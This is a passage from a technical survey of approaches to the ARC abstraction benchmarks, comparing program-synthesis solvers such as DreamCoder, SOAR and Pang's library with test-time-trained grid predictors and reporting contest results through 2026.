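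The six extra tasks are good evidence that compression helped, since each round had the same time limit and the search was enumeration without a neural network. But the researchers had chosen tasks with related solutions, and 14 still remained unsolved. Ellis and colleagues say that DreamCoder needs a collection like this, in which abstractions from easy tasks also help with hard ones. ARC as a whole is much more varied. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee compared solvers on all 400 training tasks, the MIT version solved 23.

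Banburski and colleagues tested neural guidance separately, on artificial block-sorting puzzles. The guidance made the search exponentially faster, while brute force did not finish in a reasonable time on eight-step programs. The group later judged DreamCoder's guidance too weak for ARC, because it only predicts which functions are likely and does not reason towards a solution.

### Searching from both ends

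Alford, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) instead searched from the input and the output at the same time, in *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning*. Some operations are easy to undo. If the last step of a program is a clockwise rotation, rotating the output anticlockwise gives the grid that the earlier steps must produce. Others can be undone if one of their arguments is known. If the last step puts two grids side by side and one of them is the input, the rest of the output must be the other grid. Each backward step replaces the original target with a new one that may be easier to reach.

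The solver keeps a graph of the grids it has built from the input and the targets it has worked out from the output. A neural network chooses an operation, its direction and the grids to apply it to. Once the input and output sides of the graph connect, the solver has a complete program. Alford and colleagues first trained the network on random programs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded solving a task and penalized invalid operations.

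They compared it with a version that could only work forwards:

| Problem | Forwards only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 18 ARC symmetry tasks | 14 solved | 14 solved |
| 24 Game, one operation | 87.2% | 95.2% |
| 24 Game, four operations | 67.0% | 85.3% |
| Double-and-add, unseen numbers | Failed | 100% |

In the 24 Game, the solver must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Alford and colleagues were suspicious of their method's advantage there, because the two versions should do equally well when only one operation is needed. Double-and-add shows more clearly why working backwards can help. The solver starts from 2 and must reach a target by doubling or adding one. It is hard to see which steps lead from 2 to 13, but easy to work backwards from 13. Since 13 is odd, the last step added one to 12, which is twice 6, which is twice 3, which is 2 plus one.

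The method brought no gain on ARC, although the test suited it well. All six operations in the language rotated, flipped or stacked grids, so the solver could at least partly undo each one. Many other ARC operations destroy information. For example, once a program has painted an area yellow, the output no longer shows the area's earlier colours. A solver that also learned new primitives would need a way to run each of them backwards, which Alford and colleagues left for future work.

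### A larger language

In 2024, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee applied DreamCoder to all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They wrote a language called PeARL, whose 77 primitives include operations for cropping, counting, recolouring and splitting a grid into objects. They also designed a network that can read grids of any size and compares each input with its output.

At first, the random PeARL programs used to create fantasies were so complicated that even a person could not have solved the resulting tasks, and training on them did not help with real puzzles. The researchers therefore limited the random programs to a depth of three primitives. After that, the network reduced about tenfold the number of programs DreamCoder had to try before finding a solution.

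With an hour of processor time per task, DreamCoder tried 3.1 billion programs. It solved 70 of the 400 training tasks and 18 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Under the same rules, icecuber's brute-force search solved 209 and 160. DreamCoder solved only four training tasks that icecuber did not, so it was mostly finding the same easy solutions. On another ten tasks, DreamCoder found programs that fit every demonstration but failed the test. These made up about a tenth of all the fitting programs. DreamCoder could not solve some tasks because it treats each pair of grids in isolation and can't copy a pattern from a demonstration's output into the test output.

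That run had only one wake-sleep cycle, so learned primitives probably didn't contribute to its scores. To see what each part contributed, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran several cycles with and without the neural network and the compressor, allowing two minutes of processor time per training task. The network almost doubled the number of solved tasks, while compression added only a few. A simpler network that estimated only how likely each primitive was did about as well as the full one, which also predicted how primitives combine.

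Compression sometimes reduced the score in later cycles. A new primitive that appears in many solutions gets a high probability, so DreamCoder starts using it where a simpler primitive would do. A program can therefore have a short description in the learned language and still be an overcomplicated rule. Solutions to the same tasks became longer and more complicated, and more of them failed the test.

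One explanation for the small gain is that many of PeARL's primitives were already high-level. The MIT group started with five operations, which left obvious ones such as a horizontal flip for the compressor to discover. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee started with 77 because they expected ARC to be too hard for DreamCoder to discover them all.

### Too few solved tasks

The compressor can work only on programs that the search has already found. The 77 primitives form 5,929 ordered pairs. If each of the 70 solved training tasks had a three-step solution, the solutions would contain just 140 pairs of neighbouring steps. Some pairs would recur, because some primitives are much more common than others, but few would recur often enough to justify adding a new primitive.

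The solved tasks are also the wrong ones to learn from, because they tend to be those with short solutions, which the search finds first. New primitives would help most on hard tasks, but the fragments those tasks share are in programs the solver hasn't found.

Past solutions may not be the right thing to compress. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) had 60 people build black-and-white patterns from simple shapes and let them save anything they had built as a "helper" for later patterns. In one experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one. In the other, the patterns came in groups of four with a hidden part in common, and building a pattern from that part was always at least as quick as building it from another pattern in the group. The researchers compared people's helpers with those chosen by several programs, including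 DreamCoder-style compression and a version of GPT-5.2. They concluded that people choose helpers for the tasks they expect next, and that neither compression of past solutions nor the language model could account for this.

This matters for ARC because its designers gave each task a different rule. A fragment that shortens several past solutions may never be needed again. The paper leaves open how a solver should predict future tasks. Even choosing the single best helper for past programs is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always finds it.

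### Pang's library of Python programs

Language models can get around the shortage of solved tasks because they can already write programs. In 2025 Eric Pang combined a language model with a growing library. Pang explains in *arc agi* that earlier solvers had language models write hundreds or thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, but started from scratch on the next.

Pang's library begins empty. For each task, his solver runs every stored program on the demonstrations and scores it by how many outputs and individual cells it gets right. The solver picks two programs at random, favouring those with high scores, and gives them to Grok-4, a language model from xAI, along with the task and the differences between the programs' outputs and the correct ones. Grok-4 writes new Python programs, and the best of them goes into the library even if it doesn't solve the task.

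Pang ran the solver once through the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, with one program per task. This left 538 programs in the library, since some calls to the model timed out or returned invalid code. He then ran the solver on the semi-private sets with ten programs per task, and it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

Sources differ on the cost. Pang gives $2.56 per task for ARC-AGI-1, and his results table, which Kellogg (2025) transcribes in *Bluesky Thread*, adds $3.97 for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a total of $476 for the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which is also $3.97 per task. The confusion seems to come from surveys such as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), which puts the $3.97 cost for ARC-AGI-2 next to the 77.1% score on ARC-AGI-1.

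Pang keeps DreamCoder's central idea, a library that grows from task to task, but drops the hand-made primitives, the dream phase and the measure of description length. The biggest change is that the library contains whole programs instead of common fragments. These programs serve as examples in the prompt and can steer Grok-4 towards a good idea. They don't become single steps in a new language, so they don't shrink the search from 30⁶ to 31⁴ candidates as a new primitive would.

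Pang argues that starting with an empty library avoids a weakness of hand-made languages, whose designers may have built the solutions into the primitives. This is only partly convincing, because Grok-4 already contains a great deal of knowledge from its training.

It is unclear how much the library helped. Grok-4 alone scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, about ten points below Pang's solver on each. But Pang's solver also made ten attempts, checked programs on the demonstrations and gave the model feedback on its errors. Pang compared models, prompts and ways of choosing programs on 40 training tasks, but reports no run without the library. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports that Jeremy Berman's solver, which evolves instructions in English and has no such library, scored slightly higher on ARC-AGI-1, with 79.6% at $8.42 per task. A library is therefore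 not necessary for a score at this level. It may have made Pang's solver cheaper, but confirming that would require a run without it.

General-purpose models soon overtook both solvers. Vahdati and colleagues report that by early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### SOAR: learning without a library

SOAR stores what it learns in the weights of a language model. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) present it in *Learning program synthesis with self-improving language models* as an extension of earlier self-improving systems for ARC, replacing the hand-made language with ordinary Python. A model with public weights writes candidate programs. SOAR runs them, prompts the model to repair the ones that fail, and then chooses the answer grid by a vote over the programs' outputs.

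SOAR also trains the model on its own attempts, including the failures. Suppose the model tries to write a program that moves a shape to the right, but the program moves it down. The program fails the original puzzle but correctly solves one in which shapes move down, so SOAR can pair the program with the outputs it actually produced and use the result as a training example. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, an earlier version of the paper, describes how SOAR alternates between this "hindsight" learning and further search. The training improves both the model's first attempts and its repairs.

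SOAR's hindsight examples are similar to those from DreamCoder's dream phase, in which a random program also defines an invented task. SOAR's programs come from attempts at real puzzles, so its invented tasks are probably more like ARC than random combinations of primitives. SOAR can also keep training on the puzzles it is about to answer, since a hindsight example doesn't require the correct test output.

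| | DreamCoder | Pang | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Small set of primitives, then extended | Python | Python |
| What carries over to later tasks | New primitives and network weights | Whole programs | Model weights |
| Invented practice tasks | From random programs | None | From the model's own attempts |

Vahdati and colleagues list SOAR's score on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set as 52.0%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the same figure in *ARC Prize 2025* as an improvement of "up to 52%", which is probably a slip. SOAR has no library to remove for comparison, so its result can't settle whether a library is useful. The result is consistent with the 2024 experiment on PeARL, where training the network to guide the search helped much more than adding primitives.

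## Writing a program versus predicting the answer

SOAR and Pang's solver use a neural network to write programs. Much of the progress on ARC since 2023 has come from other solvers, in which the network outputs the answer grid directly.

### Arguments for each approach

The main argument for programs is that a solver can check them on the demonstrations, which is valuable when there may be hundreds of candidates and only two attempts. Programs also work well on unfamiliar inputs. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) uses addition as an example. A program that adds gives the exact answer for any two numbers, while a network that has learned from known sums may fail on numbers far from those it saw. Because primitives can be chained to any depth, a small language can also express many rules.

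A program can only do what its language's primitives allow, and someone has to choose those primitives. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a language built to generate practice puzzles. One of its eight families of rules allows 88.4 million different programs, but no program in the language can produce an output larger than its input, as 8.6% of the demonstration and test pairs in the ARC-AGI-2 training set require.

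Direct prediction needs no such language. It also suits rules that are easier to see than to define. A person can tell that several ragged shapes are all meant to be arrows, but a program needs a definition that fits every one of them. Direct predictors scored about zero until late 2023. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of the team MindsAI then developed the first ones that did better. They kept training the network on each new puzzle before it answered.

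Chollet's position lies between the two. He distinguishes abstraction by similarity, which neural networks do well, from abstraction by exact structure, which programmers use when they notice that two pieces of code have the same form. He thinks all cognition combines them, and proposes using a neural network to choose which branches of a program search to try first. DreamCoder did this on a small scale. The 2024 essay also included Knoop's bolder claim that no existing approach could beat ARC, including OpenAI's new reasoning model o1 and others like it. Opus 4.6's score on ARC-AGI-1 had disproved that by early 2026.

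### How test-time training works

Normally a network's weights are fixed by the time it meets a new puzzle. Test-time training adjusts them on that puzzle's demonstration pairs. The solver by the team NVARC, which Nguyen and Trinh describe in detail, shows how this works. Its network is a language model with 4 billion parameters, whose vocabulary the team cut to 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a line break. For each puzzle, the solver goes through five steps:

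1. It makes 128 altered copies of the demonstrations, combining the eight ways of turning or flipping a grid with 16 ways of swapping the colours.
2. It trains a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) on these copies, going through them once. The main weights stay as they are, and the next puzzle gets a fresh adapter.
3. It presents the test input in 16 turned and recoloured versions. The network writes each answer one symbol at a time, and the solver follows every continuation whose total probability stays above 0.2.
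4. It turns each finished grid back to the original orientation and colours, then measures how probable the network finds that grid in eight new versions of the puzzle.
5. It ranks the grids and submits the best two.

The ranking formula is

score(y) = hits(y) − s(y)

where hits(y) is the number of times the search found grid y, and s(y) is the average of its negative log-probability over the eight new versions. A grid that turns up often and looks probable from every side comes out on top.

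The cut-off of 0.2 is strict. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so each version of the puzzle can yield at most five grids. A 100-cell grid passes only if the network gives its cell values an average probability of about 98.4%.

Steps 4 and 5 check the network's answer, much as a program solver checks a program by running it on the demonstrations. The check is weaker because a network can make the same mistake however the task is presented.

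On the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set, this procedure averaged 28.96% over four runs. Nguyen and Trinh scored 10.42% when they sampled answers from the same network without test-time training or the search, and had a larger language model choose between them. They removed both at once, so training alone may not explain the whole difference. But Chollet and colleagues found a similar pattern on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, when no direct predictor with fixed weights scored above 11%.

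Chollet and colleagues liken test-time training to a shallow program search, since both build solutions from existing parts. A program search has a few general primitives and can combine them in long chains. A trained network has a vast number of specialised functions in its weights, and test-time training changes how it mixes them, in small steps meant to reduce the error. If the analogy is right, test-time training should work well when the network already has something close to each part of the rule, and badly when the rule requires a long chain of steps that the network has never combined.

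### The contests of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the demonstrations and had the model debug the most promising ones. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled, and reached 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle. Knoop and Chollet estimated that reaching 85% this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, which implies a gain of about 2.7 percentage points per doubling.

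These were the leading ARC-AGI-1 results that year:

| Solver | What the network produced | Score | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Grids, with test-time training | 55.5% | Private |
| Jeremy Berman | Python programs | 53.6% | Semi-private |
| The ARChitects | Grids, with test-time training | 53.5% | Private |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Grids, with test-time training | 47.5% | Semi-private |
| Greenblatt | Python programs | 43% | Semi-private |

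MindsAI did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects. Although the scores are close, entrants on the semi-private leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 on calls to commercial models, while a private-set entry ran on about $10 of computing. Direct prediction therefore looked like a much cheaper way to get past 50%.

In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the top three entries all relied on neural networks. ARC Prize (2025) lists NVARC first with 24.03% on the private set, the ARChitects second with 16.53% and MindsAI third. The ARChitects had switched to a model that starts from a blank output grid, fills it in and then revisits its guesses.

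Writing programs sometimes scored very low on ARC-AGI-2. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work on extending SOAR to these puzzles, which ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set. Pang's solver reached 26.0% on the same set using Python programs from Grok-4, a much stronger model, so Python itself can't have been the main obstacle.

### Both approaches on the same puzzles

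Contest results don't isolate the effect of the method, because entries also differ in model, training data and budget. Li and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They had a language model write puzzle generators, then trained two networks on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to predict grids. The two networks solved different puzzles. The program writer was better at puzzles that require exact computation or combine several concepts, while the direct predictor was better at fuzzier, perceptual puzzles. Competitors had noticed something similar since late 2023. This difference is a good reason to use both methods, since a solver gets two attempts per test input and can give one to each.

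In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Simon Ouellette (2025) tested whether programs recombine better, using puzzles that combined operations in ways the solvers had not seen in training. A program synthesiser that runs its unfinished program while writing it did better than test-time fine-tuning. Ouellette suggests that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the network already has but fails to use, which is consistent with a shallow search. However, this kind of experiment depends on the solver already knowing the individual operations, and on a real ARC puzzle the whole difficulty may be that it lacks one.

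Nguyen and Trinh's experiments are more recent and use much stronger models. The main model is Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that writes tens of thousands of words of working before it answers. Without being asked for code, it wrote no Python in any of its 344 attempts at the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation puzzles. The researchers therefore let it finish its answer grid, then prompted it to write the same transformation as a Python function, which they ran on the demonstrations. If the function passed, they used it to produce a separate answer.

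| Model and puzzles | Grids only | Grids and checked programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, two long attempts, public evaluation | 49.86% | 54.03% |
| Fine-tuned model, one shorter attempt, public evaluation | 25.69% | 31.53% |
| Fine-tuned model, contest conditions, semi-private | 33.61% | 37.22% |

The first two rows are better evidence than the third because each compares ways of using the same attempts. The third compares single runs of two successive versions, so the 3.6-point difference could be partly luck.

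The original model got 123 of its 344 grids right (36%), while 76 of the 98 programs that passed the check gave the right test answer (78%). Easy puzzles probably account for some of this difference, since they are also the ones the model can write working programs for. Even so, the check helps in choosing which answer to submit. Writing the programs also takes little compute. One long attempt plus its program scored 48.47%, nearly as much as two long attempts without programs. In the fine-tuned model's test, programs made up only 4.5% of the text it generated.

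But more than a fifth of the programs that passed were wrong on the test input, which is the old problem of rules that fit the demonstrations by accident. The model had also worked out its answer before it wrote any code. The experiment therefore supports using programs to check and carry out a rule, but provides little evidence about whether they are a good way to find one.

An unintended result in the same project suggests that predicting grids and writing programs are partly separate skills, even within one network. To fit a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, onto the contest's hardware, Nguyen and Trinh deleted nearly half of its "experts", the sub-networks that share its work. The model still predicted grids about as well as before, but 91 of the 248 programs it wrote would not compile, mostly because of bad indentation. In a controlled test, restoring eight experts per layer, most of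 them chosen because the model used them when writing code, reduced the share of broken programs from 37.6% to 5.5%.

### Programs in English, and refinement loops

Jeremy Berman's 2024 solver evolved Python functions. It generated hundreds, ranked them on the demonstrations and had a language model improve the best ones. For ARC-AGI-2, Berman kept this procedure but replaced the Python with plain English instructions, because many of the new rules were too complicated to express neatly in code. A second language model applies the instructions to the demonstrations, so the solver can still score them.

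Berman's method is hard to place on either side of the dispute. The instructions are an explicit rule that someone can read and test, like a program. But a neural network carries them out, and it may follow a correct instruction wrongly or produce the right grid from a vague one. Berman accepted a less reliable check in order to use a language that nobody had to design.

By the end of 2025 ARC Prize was using the term "refinement loop" for solvers that repeatedly propose an answer, get feedback and improve it. One example is the company Poetiq's solver, which ARC Prize credits with 54% on ARC-AGI-2. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's system uses a language model to write code for each puzzle, runs the code, fixes the errors and combines several independent runs. The ARChitects' grid-filling model also improves its own guesses, but without writing a program, so the term covers both program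 writing and direct prediction.

One can reasonably object to counting Poetiq's result as a win for symbolic methods, because the only symbolic part is the interpreter that runs the code. A neural network generates the idea, the program and the repairs. AlexNot's 13.33% on the public evaluation set is a fairer measure of what symbolic search can do alone. Still, Nguyen and Trinh's gains of four to six points on the public puzzles show that the interpreter contributes something.

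### The 2026 results

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed the Grand Prize threshold of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competes as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and that the research group Tufa Labs came second. The winning score the year before was 24.03%.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains whether the systems built by Chen and the other three teams write programs, predict grids or do both. The scores alone therefore can't settle the dispute, but readers can settle it by checking the winning solutions' code, which is open source.

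Nguyen and Trinh's own entry does both. In its best version, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can run a draft program on the demonstrations up to twice and see the errors before it commits to an answer. This version scored 56.67% on the semi-private set, far below Chen's private score. The tool made only a small difference. In a full-length rehearsal on the public evaluation puzzles, the version with the tool solved 60.47% of the test inputs, compared with 59.88% for the version that answered directly.

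### Writing down the rules of a game

Programs have a different job in ARC-AGI-3. In each game, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid and a set of legal actions. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people need when they first play the game, so careless experiments lower the score.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents Schema, a harness in which a language model writes each game's rules as a program. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts how each action changes the objects, tests the code against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program. Programs can be checked much better in these games than in the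 original puzzles because every move supplies another example, and a false rule is less likely to fit a hundred moves by accident than three demonstration pairs.

Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.33% on the same set in ARC Prize's own test. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which Schema scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result, which can only raise the average. The reruns can hardly explain a gain of more than 80 points, but memory might explain a good part of it. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarise older material when space runs out. Neither involves writing the game's rules as a program.

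ARC Prize defends its standard setup as the fair way to compare companies' models, The Decoder reports, since it leaves out settings that only one provider offers. The choice still matters a great deal in December 2026. Faisal gives these ARC-AGI-3 scores, without naming the set of games:

| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
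| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapter keeps the model's reasoning state between moves. Progress has been fast even without such help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records a best verified score of 0.51% on the semi-private games in March, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup in September.

Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, in which systems must run offline, with 72.56%. The Duck, its entry for an earlier round, wrote and ran Python as it played, while the other two winners of that round only chose an action at each step. Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and to giving the model images of the game. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools made the system worse.
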